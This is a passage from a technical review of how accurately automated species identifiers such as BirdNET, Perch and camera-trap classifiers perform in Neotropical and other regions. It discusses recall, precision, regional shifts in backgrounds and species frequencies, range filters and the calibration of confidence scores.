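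Results for tropical forest look somewhat worse when sorted by vegetation type. Recall was 0.41 in moist tropical and subtropical forest, compared with 0.55 in temperate broadleaf forest and 0.66 in temperate conifer forest. But the moist forest sites include African and Asian ones, where BirdNET does poorly for other reasons. Wetlands had the lowest precision of any habitat, at 0.55. Pérez-Granados and Schuchmann found much higher precision in the Pantanal, a wetland, but they tested only three birds with distinctive calls, and results for a few well-chosen species can be much better than results for every bird at a site.

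Performance can vary more between species than between regions. When Funosas and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.75, the Chestnut-capped Brushfinch, a bird of Neotropical mountain forests, kept most of its correct detections and lost nearly all its false ones. The Great Reed Warbler, which breeds in Europe, lost at least 90% of its correct detections, and its F1 stayed below 0.3 at every threshold they tried. The three earlier precision figures they collected for the Common Raven were 0.29, 0.66 and 0.94.

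The figures above apply only to BirdNET version 2.4. The *BirdNET+ V3.0 model developer preview* (2025) lists a much larger and more diverse training set among its improvements. Researchers at the University of Würzburg expect a new phone app, BirdNET Live, to work well for them in the lowland rainforest of Ecuador, but this is untested.

### Sixteen species or 245

The best-known argument about BirdNET in the Neotropics took place in PNAS in December 2024. De Araújo, who studies birdsong in Argentina and Brazil, wrote a letter with three main objections to a study the journal had published by Sethi and colleagues, who replied to each.

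His most striking objection is that BirdNET yielded enough data for only 16 bird species from about 46,000 minutes of Brazilian recordings. He estimates that a single recorder in the forests of Pará should pick up about 56 species in its first day, and that 25 recorders, as many as Sethi and colleagues used, should pick up 245. The Brazilian recordings contain almost 13 times as much audio as those 25 recorders would collect in a day.

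An expert adds a species to the 245 after hearing it once, whereas the 16 are only the species with enough high-scoring detections for Sethi and colleagues to check. Nobody knows how many other Brazilian species BirdNET identified correctly, and the 245 would have been considerably smaller if the expert had been held to the same standard. Dividing 16 by 245, which gives under 7%, therefore doesn't estimate BirdNET's recall.

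Sethi and colleagues reply that they measured what BirdNET detected and made no claims about what it missed. They add that the estimate of 56 species comes from a different habitat. They have a good case on habitat, which De Araújo's own letter supports. He points out that the recorders stood in pastures and riverside forest, although the paper described the site as tropical forest. This explains why 12 of the 16 species are typical of open country, and it makes a figure for intact forest the wrong comparison. But he also gives a second comparison that avoids most of this problem. He expects 25 recorders to pick up 107 species in a day in the Caatinga, a dry scrubland with some of the poorest birdlife in Brazil, so pasture and riverside forest in Pará are unlikely to hold only 16.

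Their defence that they never meant to describe whole communities is weaker. They admitted in the original paper that BirdNET detected only small parts of the communities. But they opened by asking how reliably one model could monitor bird communities, and they promised "community and species-level insight" in the abstract. A reader could reasonably have expected more than trends in a few common species.

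They also object that De Araújo's figures come from human listeners and not from any automated method. The figures are from Barros De Araújo, Lima and colleagues (2024), who analysed 14,045 one-minute recordings of Brazilian birds and frogs in *Acoustic monitoring of anurans and birds in tropical biomes* to work out how much listening a survey needs. The study gives no reason to think another program would beat BirdNET, but expert listening is the right comparison for measuring what BirdNET misses, and Funosas and colleagues later used it.

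De Araújo's last objection is that Sethi and colleagues blamed the shortage of Brazilian training data while overlooking two Brazilian archives, WikiAves and the Fonoteca Neotropical Jacques Vielliard, which together hold nearly 360,000 sound recordings. Sethi and colleagues reply that Xeno-canto and the Macaulay Library hold "well over 90 million", which makes the Brazilian archives look tiny. That figure can't refer to sounds alone. The Macaulay Library received its two-millionth sound recording in October 2023, according to Living Bird's *2 Millionth Sound Recording Uploaded into Macaulay Library* (2024), and Xeno-canto had close to a million recordings in 2025. All About Birds' *A Celebration of Sound* mentions tens of millions of photographs in the Macaulay Library, which probably account for most of the 90 million. The Brazilian archives would add about 12% to the roughly three million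 sounds in the two larger collections, nearly all of it from the region where BirdNET needs more data.

Their stronger reply is that only 34 of the 1,962 species on WikiAves have more than 1,000 samples, so the archive, like the larger ones, has too few recordings of rare birds. They also say that nobody should recommend adding these recordings before testing whether they help. The extra recordings could well help identify rarer species, though they may do little for distant calls in a noisy forest. De Araújo was right to bring up the archives, and they look worth trying, but he gave no evidence that they would close the gap.

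Neither side had measured recall. Funosas and colleagues did so a year later, in a paper co-authored by De Araújo and by Mao-Ning Tuanmu, who had signed Sethi and colleagues' reply. Their results support De Araújo's complaint that BirdNET misses much of a Neotropical bird community, but also show that it finds far more than his comparison implied, at least with a low threshold.

### Why one study found 71% and the other more than 90%

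The precision figures in the two studies are compatible because the studies used different score thresholds. Funosas and colleagues kept every detection that scored at least 0.1, while Sethi and colleagues used a minimum of 0.80. Raising the threshold usually removes false detections faster than correct ones, as Amorós-Ausina and colleagues found for the Thrush-like Wren.

The choice of species also matters. Funosas and colleagues' average includes every bird that BirdNET reported at a site, not only the common and noisy ones.

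The two studies also used experts differently. Sethi and colleagues' experts judged clips that BirdNET had already labelled. Funosas and colleagues counted a detection as false whenever the annotator had not marked that species there, so a correct detection of a faint call that the annotator overlooked would count as false. This probably makes their precision figures slightly too low.

Raising the confidence threshold to get higher precision means missing more calls. In the example of 100 Neotropical calls, BirdNET makes 65 detections at a threshold of 0.1, and 46 are correct. Bick and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.80 discarded 81% of BirdNET's detections in Norway. If the same share were lost here, only 12 detections would remain. Nearly all of them might be correct, but recall would be at most 12%. The share lost may well be different in the Neotropics, where nobody has published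 this comparison on a large scale.

An earlier literature review by Pérez-Granados, *BirdNET* (2023), found that precision was usually around 72–85% and recall ranged from 33% to 84%. Because recall varies so much, a precision figure is of little use without the recall and the threshold.

### Which uses survive missed calls

Low recall does least harm when an ecologist only needs to know whether a common bird uses a site. If BirdNET detects each call with probability r, the chance that it detects at least one of n calls is:

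chance of finding the species = 1 − (1 − r)^n

| Calls in the recordings | Recall 0.46 | Recall 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 12% |
| 5 | 95% | 47% |
| 20 | More than 99% | 92% |

The tools will detect a kiskadee that calls all day even at a strict threshold, but they probably won't detect a forest bird that calls once a week. The formula treats each call as a separate chance of detection, so it overestimates the odds when all 20 calls come from one distant bird behind a noisy stream.

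Comparisons over time can also be valid, as long as BirdNET misses about the same share of calls throughout. Occupancy models use repeated recordings to estimate how often a tool misses a bird that is present. They need some correct detections, so they can't help with a species that BirdNET never recognises, and the simpler versions assume there are no false detections.

In *Methodological choices influence ecological inference in passive acoustic monitoring*, Piatti, de Sousa and colleagues tested how much these choices affect results for the Common Pauraque, a nightjar, at seven sites in and around the southern Pantanal. They ran 97,906 one-minute recordings through BirdNET and through a classifier they had trained on recordings from the region, and checked both against 1,199 recordings they had annotated by hand. BirdNET's recall fell quickly as the confidence threshold rose, and its highest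 F1 was 0.78, at a threshold of 0.10.

The team then used two kinds of statistical model to estimate how weather affected the bird's calling. In every version, the pauraque called less on warm and humid nights, although in one the effect of temperature was too weak to distinguish from zero. The size of the effects was much less consistent, and the estimated effect of temperature varied fifteenfold among the occupancy models. On the coolest nights, the estimated chance that the bird was calling was above 90% with BirdNET at a threshold of 0.10, but about 20% with the local classifier at a threshold of 0.95. Both the detector and the threshold differ here, so the detector alone may not account for the gap.

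False detections can add up over a night. BirdNET reported the pauraque on 64.5% of nights and the local classifier on 25.3%. Each night had about 56 recordings, and one detection was enough to mark the bird as present. A detector that wrongly reported the bird in just 1% of recordings without it would mark it as present on 43% of silent nights (1 − 0.99^56). An ecologist could trust BirdNET's detections to show whether pauraques prefer cool nights, but not how many nights they call.

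Species counts are affected more. Funosas and colleagues found that BirdNET detected 56% of species in the tropics and 82% in Europe. At those rates, a tropical region with 300 species would appear to have 168, and a European one with 100 would appear to have 82. The tropical region would look only about twice as rich instead of three times, even with every false record removed. Comparing how common two species are is just as risky, since BirdNET may find most of one species' calls and few of the other's.

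The riskiest use is to treat a missing detection as evidence that a bird is absent. In the monitoring that regulators require of oil and gas projects, the absence of a threatened species could affect what a company may do. If such a survey used BirdNET alone, a bird missing from the output might be absent, silent, or one of the 178 listed species that BirdNET never identified. For a particular rare bird, it is safer to set the threshold as low as the team has time to check, listen to every candidate, and search part of the audio by ear for calls that BirdNET missed.

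## Why performance falls in a new region

In Central and South America, BirdNET never identified 178 species that experts heard at sites where its list included them, so adding a species to a model's list is evidently not enough. When a tool moves to a new region, the scenery, the background noise, the species, their relative numbers and often the equipment all change together. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, attributed accuracy that sometimes "falls off catastrophically" in a new region to both new backgrounds and species absent from the training data. Telling the causes apart requires changing one while holding the others constant. Few experiments do this well, and most of the best come from outside the Neotropics.

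### The background behind the animal

In *Can CNN-based species classification generalise across variation in habitat* (2022), Norman, Bischoff and colleagues kept the region, the animals and the type of camera the same. They used 378,000 labelled pictures from one project in Malaysian Borneo, where the land ranges from untouched rainforest through logged forest to oil palm. They rated the disturbance around each camera on a five-level scale and trained a network on pictures from one level at a time.

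The pictures were divided into training and test sets in two ways. In the first, pictures from one camera could appear in both sets, but pictures from the same burst could not. In the second, a tenth of the cameras were held back for testing. Each test covered 14 kinds of animal, all of which also appeared in the training pictures, so species missing from training did not affect the results.

| Test pictures | Mean F1 |
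|---|---|
| Familiar cameras, familiar level of disturbance | 0.76 |
| New cameras, familiar level of disturbance | 0.32 |
| New cameras, new level of disturbance | 0.27 |

Performance fell 44 points when the network moved to a new camera in the same kind of forest, and only 5 more when the kind of forest changed. About nine tenths of the loss therefore occurred between similar sites. This split is approximate because the two tests may not have used the same 14 animals, and because a network that has already dropped to 0.32 doesn't have much further to fall.

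Norman and colleagues then trained the network on more levels of disturbance while keeping the total number of pictures the same. F1 in a level missing from the training set was 0.27 with one training level, 0.36 with two, and 0.41 with three or four. Because the number of pictures was fixed, the gain came from their variety. In the American Southwest, Beery and colleagues found that training on more pictures from the same cameras hardly improved performance at new cameras.

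Cropping the picture to the animal helped much more. At new cameras in an unfamiliar level of disturbance, it raised F1 from 0.27 to 0.62 when the training data covered one level, and from 0.41 to 0.73 when it covered four. However, MegaDetector missed some animals, mostly those walking into or out of the frame, and counting these as errors lowered accuracy by about 5%.

Cropping removes background, but it also enlarges the animal, and the Borneo test doesn't show which of the two matters more. Vyskočil and Picek came closer to an answer in *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*. They used Beery and colleagues' American pictures, cropped them with MegaDetector, and then erased the background left inside the crop with Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects. These are the average accuracies of their three networks:

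| Input | Familiar cameras | New camera | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 84.6% | 55.9% | 28.7 points |
| Cropped to the animal | 89.0% | 75.7% | 13.3 points |
| Cropped, remaining background erased | 87.3% | 73.5% | 13.8 points |

Cropping cut the error in the new place from 44% to 24%. Erasing the rest of the background did not reduce it further on average. One reason is that Segment Anything made mistakes on infrared pictures and small animals, so it probably erased parts of some animals too. But a gap of 13 or 14 points remained with hardly any background left, so something else must also differ between cameras. The light, the angle and the distance to the animal are obvious candidates.

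The new-camera column should be read with caution because Vyskočil and Picek tested on the validation pictures, and Beery and colleagues drew the new-camera pictures in that set from a single camera. The halving does, however, fit Beery and colleagues' own result at nine new cameras.

### Clearings, riverbanks and goats

Background and species usually change together in the field. *DeepForestVisionV2* reports results from three settings in one Ugandan park, Kibale, that help to separate their effects. The developers designed the tool's first version, which had 35 labels, for cameras near the ground under closed forest. The second version has 64, with more birds, monkeys, water animals and livestock.

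| Setting | Videos | Accuracy, 35 labels | Accuracy, 64 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest interior | 17,899 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Riverbank | 1,016 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Park edge | 146 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The developers counted a broad label such as "monkey" as correct for the first version, which made its task easier. Both versions lost 16 or 17 points at the riverbank. The open view, the distance to the animals and the detector's mistakes are more likely causes than missing labels, which can't explain the drop. Only 35 of the 1,016 riverbank videos show animals that the first version had no separate label for, and the new labels did not raise accuracy. The developers describe the riverbank test as small and want more cameras and seasons before anyone relies on it.

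The cause is much clearer at the park edge, where 50 of the 146 videos showed goats and the first version had no label for them. Its accuracy could not have exceeded 66%, and it reached 62%, so nearly all of its errors there came from goats. These errors mattered because the cameras were meant to warn farmers of monkeys and chimpanzees raiding crops. With a goat label, false alarms fell from 11 to none, while missed raids rose from 3 to 5.

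The forest interior is the most favourable of the three tests because the project that filmed the test videos also supplied 165,942 of the training videos, from earlier work in the same park.

### Too few examples of each species

The best evidence on scarce training data comes from plants, because the yearly PlantCLEF contest moved from one flora to another. In 2018 its species came mostly from Europe and North America. For 2019, the organisers chose 10,000 species from the Guiana Shield and the northern Amazon (Goëau, Bonnet and Joly, 2019, *Overview of LifeCLEF Plant Identification task 2019*).

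Only about a third as many training images per species were available as the year before. Most of the 434,251 images came from web searches, which often return the same photograph for several species of a genus, and some species had a single image. The test set was much cleaner, with 742 plants identified in the field by Marie-Françoise Prévost, a botanist who studied the flora of French Guiana for more than 40 years. Five other botanists tried to identify 117 of them from the photographs.

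| Share identified correctly | 2018, mostly temperate | 2019, Amazonian |
|---|---|---|
| Best botanist | 96% | 67.5% |
| Median botanist | 80% | 37.6% |
| Best software | 84% | 31.6% |

The botanists had not learned from web images, so their results are a rough measure of how much harder the Amazonian plants are inherently to identify. Goëau and colleagues point out that the region has more species in a given area, that they are harder to reach, and that botanists have fewer books and specimens to consult. Photographs also leave out a plant's smell, the feel of its leaves and the shape of its roots.

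The best botanist lost 28 points between the two years and the best software lost 52. If the flora itself accounts for 28 of the software's lost points, scarce and noisy training images could account for the other 24. The same calculation with the median botanist, who lost 42 points, leaves only 10. Neither figure is precise, because different people identified different plants in the two years, but both suggest that much of the drop in the tropics would remain even if tropical plants had as many training images as temperate ones.

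More images seemed to help. After the contest, a Czech team corrected a formatting bug in its entry, which then scored 41%, above the third-best botanist. The team had added 238,009 images, mostly scans of dried herbarium specimens, and the organisers think these account for most of the gain. However, the team had also adjusted its answers for the different species frequencies in the test, and it did not enter a version without the extra images.

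The 2022 contest covered 80,000 species from the whole world. Goëau, Bonnet and Joly (2022), in *Overview of PlantCLEF 2022*, score each answer by the rank of the right species, giving 1 if it comes first, 1/2 if second and 1/3 if third, then average over species. They break the results down by region, averaging over all the entries:

| Region | Training images per species | Score |
|---|---|---|
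| Papuasia (New Guinea and nearby islands) | 89 | 0.520 |
| Middle Europe | 94 | 0.499 |
| Northeastern United States | 98 | 0.476 |
| Southwestern Europe | 90 | 0.474 |
| Brazil | 79 | 0.452 |
| Central America | 87 | 0.433 |
| Mexico | 88 | 0.407 |
| Western South America | 80 | 0.402 |

Mexico and western South America have the two lowest scores. Across the 51 regions with more than a handful of species, the correlation between images per species and score is about 0.64, so the number of images accounts for roughly 40% of the variation in scores. It doesn't explain the difference between Mexico and Papuasia, which have almost the same number of images but are at opposite ends of the ranking. Brazil scores slightly better than its image count would predict.

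Goëau and colleagues do not explain the result for Papuasia, but it may come from how they calculated the regional scores. A region's score covers every test species that grows there, even if the photographs were taken elsewhere, and the test photographs came from users of the plant app Pl@ntNet. Only 439 species from Papuasia are in the test, compared with 1,477 from Mexico. Many of the 439 may be crops, garden plants and weeds that grow all over the tropics and are easy to recognise. Small islands also score highly, which fits this guess.

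The contest probably understates the effect of scarcity, because the organisers limited each species to about 100 images and the regional averages range only from 78 to 99 images per species. In the CLIP results of Udandarao and colleagues, accuracy rose by a steady number of points with each tenfold increase in images, which is a better guide to what happens between 5 images and 500.

### When common species become rare

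Label shift, a change in how common each species is, has a simple correction. By Bayes' rule, the probability of species y given a picture or sound x is proportional to p(x | y) × p(y), that is, how well x fits the species times how common the species is. If p(x | y) stays the same in the new place, dividing by the old frequency and multiplying by the new one gives the right answer:

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x) × p_new(y) ÷ p_old(y)

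The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. In the earlier example of the dim picture of a small deer, the classifier gives white-tailed deer a probability of 10/13 and red brocket 3/13. In the new forest, brockets are ten times as common as in the training data and white-tailed deer a tenth as common. Multiplying the brocket's probability by 10 and the white-tailed deer's by 0.1 gives 30/13 and 1/13, or 30 to 1 in favour of the brocket.

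The same arithmetic governs precision. Take a detector that finds 90% of the windows in which a bird calls and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others, and run it on 10,000 windows:

| | Bird in 1 window in 10 | Bird in 1 window in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Windows with the bird | 1,000 | 10 |
| Correct detections | 900 | 9 |
| False alarms | 90 | about 100 |
| Precision | 91% | 8% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but to keep 90% precision for the rarer bird, it would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100. BirdNET does better than that for the average Neotropical species, with about 3 false detections per 100,000 windows. If it also finds 46% of the calls, its precision is 94% for a bird that calls in one window in a thousand, but 13% for a bird that calls in one window in 100,000, which is about three seconds of song in three and a half days. A tropical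 forest has many species that call this rarely, so rarity lowers precision more there than in a European wood, even when the software works equally well in both.

Correcting a classifier for new species frequencies brings modest gains in practice. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021), it raised a plant classifier's accuracy by 3.4%. The paper also compares ways to estimate those frequencies from unlabelled pictures, as an ecologist in a new forest would need to do.

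Adjusting a model's scores for the species frequencies of a new region also fails when the animals look different there. In *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a study of Japanese camera traps, a model used in a new region, Wakayama, labelled hares, wild boar and raccoon dogs as sika deer, the dominant species, with scores of 0.97 to 0.99. A score of 0.97 means odds of 32 to 1, so the adjustment would change a hare's label from deer only if hares were at least 32 times as common relative to deer as in the training data. Changed species frequencies may have contributed to these errors, but the pictures probably changed too. Some of the apparent loss came from wrong human labels. After the researchers corrected them, macro F1 at unfamiliar camera placements rose from 0.38–0.79 to 0.53–0.88.

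*OCELOT* (van Merriënboer, Harrell and colleagues at Google, 2026) estimates local species frequencies for the whole world. The team trained a model on about 2 billion GBIF records of 100,000 kinds of organism, together with satellite data on vegetation and terrain. They propose multiplying a classifier's output by the model's estimates, which adds location to the formula above. Because the records cluster where people go, the team held out blocks of land up to 600 kilometres across from training and tested the model on them. The satellite data improved the model's ranking of places for each species by 51%, but only to a score of 0.115, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The estimates are weakest in remote forests, where ecologists most need them.

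The estimates are also limited because they describe each species' share of people's records, which may differ from its share of the sounds a recorder picks up. People report toucans more readily than small brown birds that stay in the undergrowth, while a recorder on a tree picks up loud birds whatever they look like.

### A species that the filter removes

The range filter is a cruder version of the same correction. It multiplies each species' score by 1 if the species is on the local list and by 0 if it isn't, so a species missing from the list can't be identified, however clear its call.

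The rufous-faced warbler (*Abroscopus albogularis*), a small Asian bird, is the worst case that Funosas and colleagues found. They report that it was present in 969 recordings, but BirdNET never identified it, and BirdNET's automatic species lists included it in only 111 cases. BirdNET builds these lists from eBird, so they can leave out a bird that few birdwatchers have reported from an area. The lists don't explain every miss, because BirdNET also missed the bird when it was listed.

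The study has fewer than 500 one-minute recordings from Asia, so the figure of 969 probably counts calls or three-second windows. If it counts calls, this one warbler accounts for more than a tenth of the calls experts marked in Asia, and a single gap in the lists noticeably lowered BirdNET's recall there.

The filter did less harm in the Neotropics. It wrongly removed 6% of the species that experts marked in Central and South America, the same share as in Europe, compared with 10% in Asia and 1% in North America. This agrees with BirdNET's *Creating Your Own Species List*, which puts South America among the regions that eBird covers well and much of Africa and Asia among those it covers poorly. But the filter still removed 28 species that no change of threshold can bring back.

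The BirdNET team calls its newer range model intentionally coarse. It advises researchers who know their area to use a list drawn up by local experts, but such a list is not easy to settle on. In *Species lists for BirdNET Analyzer* (2026), a discussion on the conservation technology forum WILDLABS, somebody studying birds in one region of Panama describes four candidates:

| Source of the list | Species |
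|---|---|
| An ornithologist's own counts in the region | 165 |
| eBird records from the region | 510 |
| GBIF records from the region | 561 |
| iNaturalist records from all of Panama | 945 |

If every absent species produced false detections at the same rate, the longest list would produce nearly six times as many as the shortest. The shortest would leave out every bird the ornithologist never came across, including many of the rare ones the recorders might have found. The 510 species from eBird look like the best starting point, and the ornithologist could then remove the implausible ones.

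A compromise is to keep every species and use the range model to raise or lower each one's score. *Beyond Discrimination* (2026) applies this to BirdNET and Perch and evaluates it on recordings from eastern Australia and the northeastern United States. Both regions have many birdwatchers, so success there would not show how well the method works where the range model is poor.

### Microphones, dialects and similar species

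Differences in equipment, dialect and similar species are the hardest causes to separate, because recordings from a new region usually have all three. BirdNET identified the Common Sandpiper reliably in Norway but hardly ever in Taiwan, and any of these differences could be the reason. Norman and colleagues cite an earlier contest in which bird detectors did poorly with unfamiliar noise, recording equipment or mixes of species. They also cite a whistle classifier for marine mammals that lost 14.4% of its accuracy on whistles from a different region, which is the clearest sign that the calls themselves can differ enough between regions to reduce accuracy.

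Funosas and colleagues think that dialects and scarce training data make each other's effects worse. A model trained on few recordings of a species may learn only the dialect in those recordings, and then miss the same species a few hundred kilometres away. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Cortés-Parra and colleagues found that South American birds with larger ranges were only slightly harder to identify, which weakly supports the idea.

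They also suggest that BirdNET has more trouble where more species live together. Their results by habitat fit this only in part:

| Habitat | Species marked | Recall | Species listed but never identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert (one site) | 13 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Temperate conifer forest | 50 | 0.66 | 10% |
| Boreal forest | 79 | 0.41 | 29% |
| Moist tropical and subtropical forest | 605 | 0.41 | 33% |

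Boreal forest, the conifer forest of the far north, has few bird species, and BirdNET's lists included every one that the experts marked there. Its recall was still 0.41, the same as in moist tropical forest, and the share of species that it listed but never identified was nearly the same. The boreal recall estimate comes from few sites, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.52. Even so, a recall of 0.41 in a tropical forest is not by itself evidence of a problem specific to the tropics, since recall can be as low in a quiet northern forest.

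Distance from the microphone may lower performance in all these forests, since the clean recordings used in training contain few faint, faraway birds. An experimenter can isolate the effect of distance by moving the microphone while keeping the call the same. *Bird-Call Recognition Across Distance* (2026) uses this design for 20 species that occur around Los Angeles, comparing BirdNET's score at each distance with its score for the same species at one foot. The same test could be run inexpensively with antbirds and tinamous.

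### Causes between regions and causes between neighbours

Most problems with the view of the animal can arise between two cameras in the same forest, because the background, light, angle and distance all change when somebody moves a camera to the next valley. The resulting losses in performance were large in both Borneo and the American Southwest, so they are not specific to the tropics. Sound recordings have the same problem wherever recorders differ in model, height or surroundings, as they did on Rumelt and colleagues' trail system in Peru.

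Species proportions also differ between neighbouring sites and change from month to month at a single camera, as Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*. The differences are larger between continents. A species that appears in one picture in ten on one continent may appear in one in a thousand on another, or in none.

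Scarce training examples, dialects and many similar species are regional causes, because every site in the region has them. Gaps in the range lists and in the model's species list are also regional, but they explain little about Neotropical birds, which BirdNET covers almost as well as European ones. These gaps matter more for groups that developers have neglected, such as frogs, and for tools whose labels suit only one habitat. In Kibale, the lack of a goat label became a problem only a short way from the forest, where there were goats.

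For a bird survey in Peru, the remaining regional causes are therefore scarce data for each species, dialects and similar species. For tree-dwelling mammals, scarce data probably matter most, since SpeciesNet had more than 1,000 training images for only three of the region's canopy primates. Nobody has measured how much of the performance loss in a Neotropical forest comes from these causes and how much from local ones. Norman and colleagues' figure of nine tenths comes from a test in which the animals were the same throughout, so it doesn't measure the loss caused by new species.

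Local and regional causes need different remedies. Cropping pictures and training on pictures from many kinds of sites reduce local losses without any pictures of new species. To reduce regional losses, a project needs labelled examples of the species it wants to find, and a thousand more pictures from a camera it already uses would add very little.

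## Whether confidence scores reveal the errors

When an ecologist runs a tool in a new forest, it outputs a table of detections, each with a species, a time and a confidence score. If wrong detections got low scores, the ecologist could deal with much of the lost accuracy by checking only the low-scoring rows.

BirdNET's output table has no row, and so no confidence score, for a call it misses. The table lists no antpittas whether the forest has none or BirdNET missed them all. Camera traps have the same problem when the detector misses an animal and the software labels the picture blank.

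A wrong name appears in the output with a confidence score. Any tool with a fixed species list will produce some wrong names, because it will encounter species that are not on the list. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why this is unavoidable. Scientists have yet to describe an estimated 86% of land species. Only about 65% of the more than 2 million described species have a record in GBIF. Developers also often train on a checklist for one region or purpose, which leaves out species that are well documented elsewhere.

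A softmax classifier gives an unlisted animal the name of a listed one, as it did with the house cat in the earlier example of three wild cats. Its score may be no lower than the score for a listed animal, because softmax depends only on the differences between the raw numbers. Raw numbers of −8, −9 and −10, which suggest that the picture resembles none of the three cats, give the same scores as 2, 1 and 0.

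The sigmoid function, which bird-sound models use, would turn −8 into 0.0003, so these models can reject every species on the list. But this works only if the raw numbers are low, and an unlisted antbird that sounds like a listed one may get a raw number of 2 and a score of 0.88. Models that match pictures with text have a similar weakness, according to *TerraIncognita* (2025), because they choose from a limited set of names the user supplies.

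### From a score to a chance of being right

A model is calibrated if, among all its answers with a score of 0.8, 80% are right, and likewise for every other score. To measure how far a model is from this, researchers sort its answers into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share of right answers:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |accuracy in the band − average score in the band|

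For example, a classifier might give these results:

| Band | Share of answers | Average score | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 30% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Low | 20% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.08. The signed version, which is the average score minus accuracy, is 0.06, so the classifier is overconfident overall.

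A low calibration error doesn't make a model useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model can reach zero calibration error by ignoring its input. If 60% of the pictures from a forest show agoutis, a program that always answers "agouti" with a score of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated.

BirdNET's scores are not calibrated, so Wood and Kahl (2024), in *Guidelines for appropriate use of BirdNET scores and other detector outputs*, recommend either reviewing every detection down to a chosen score or converting the scores to probabilities. The conversion fits a logistic curve to checked detections, as Amorós-Ausina and colleagues did for the Pantanal wrens. The simplest version uses the score itself:

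chance of being right = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(intercept + slope × score)))

Suppose that the slope for one bird is 6 at two sites, but the intercept is −4 at site A and −7 at site B:

| Score | Chance of being right at A | Chance of being right at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 88% | 27% |

An ecologist who fitted the curve at A and used it at B would expect about seven in ten detections with a score of 0.8 to be correct, but only one in ten would be. The drop of 3 in the intercept divides the odds of a correct detection by e³, or about 20. Label shift alone could cause this if the bird were 20 times rarer at B, even if the software handled every sound equally well at both sites.

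For a 90% chance of being right at site A, the threshold is (ln 9 + 4) ÷ 6, or 1.03, which is higher than any possible score. Symes and colleagues warn that such a result means the target cannot be reached. In their own example, they checked 200 Canada Goose detections, recorded on one day at eight sites within about 700 metres of each other, and found that a score of 0.72 gave a 90% chance of being right. That threshold applies to those geese in that area. A video protocol for the European Robin, *Enhancing an Avian Sound Recognition Model's Detection Precision via Logistic Regression* (2026), accordingly sets thresholds by species and by site.

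Even within Europe, the best confidence threshold varies between projects. Funosas, Barbaro and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of BirdNET to infer European bird communities*, found that the best threshold for listing the species in a recording was 0.3 in two collections and 0.45 in a third. At those thresholds, 59% to 68% of the reported species were correct.

### Whether scores fall when accuracy falls

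If confidence scores fell by as much as accuracy did, a curve relating the two in one place would remain valid in another. Ovadia and colleagues tested this for image classifiers by distorting the test pictures in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions got stronger.

The study also tested temperature scaling, which divides every raw number by a constant T before computing the scores. A T of 2 turns the wild-cat scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 into 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so the classifier becomes less confident without changing its answer. A T chosen on ordinary pictures gave good calibration on similar pictures, but the calibration error rose sharply as the distortions became stronger. Averaging the answers of several separately trained networks worked better, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Most methods still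 produced confident answers when classifiers of handwritten digits were given pictures of letters.

Recent tests use real changes of place. In *SatoyamaCT*, the researchers trained a classifier of five mammals on two Japanese regions, tested it on the third, and then repeated the test with temperature scaling:

| Test region | Accuracy | Calibration error | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
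| Mie | 83.9% | 0.047 | 0.021 |
| Shizuoka | 81.6% | 0.069 | 0.031 |
| Wakayama | 59.3% | 0.088 | 0.147 |

Before temperature scaling, the model's average confidence score was lower in Wakayama (at most 0.68) than in Mie (at least 0.79). These bounds follow from the reported accuracy and calibration error, because the gap between average score and accuracy can't exceed the calibration error. Someone comparing the averages would have noticed a problem. Temperature scaling then halved the calibration error in the two easier regions but made it much worse in Wakayama. It probably raised the scores, which had been too low in the easier regions. This standard correction can therefore make the drop in scores less noticeable in the region where the warning is most needed.

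A drop in the average also doesn't identify the individual errors, such as the hares and wild boar that the classifier labelled as deer with scores of at least 0.97. Calibration doesn't always get worse when accuracy does, either. Among the camera positions within Wakayama, the classifier was least accurate beside a field, at 47%, but its calibration error there was 0.082, compared with 0.121 beside a pond, where it was 73% accurate.

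For bird sounds, Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers*, compared four models on soundscapes that experts had annotated. They left out BirdNET because its training data overlap with these recordings. The table gives the signed error in percentage points for two of the models, Perch 2.0 and AudioProtoPNet, which compares each sound with typical patterns it has learned for every species:

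| Recordings | Perch 2.0 | AudioProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Peruvian Amazon | −10.9 | +6.2 |
| Coffee farms, Colombia and Costa Rica | −2.5 | +11.7 |
| Hawaii | −15.9 | −1.2 |
| Sapsucker Woods, New York | −1.4 | +11.9 |
| Powdermill, Pennsylvania | −22.5 | −6.9 |

Perch was underconfident everywhere, so a strict threshold would discard many good detections. AudioProtoPNet was overconfident on both Neotropical collections, which is more dangerous for a species list. But the tropics don't stand out, since Perch's smallest and largest calibration errors both came from the northeastern United States, where bird recordings are plentiful. When Schwinger and colleagues pooled all the recordings, Perch's calibration error shrank to 0.9 points, less than in any single collection, so a pooled figure is a poor guide to how reliable the scores are in a particular forest.

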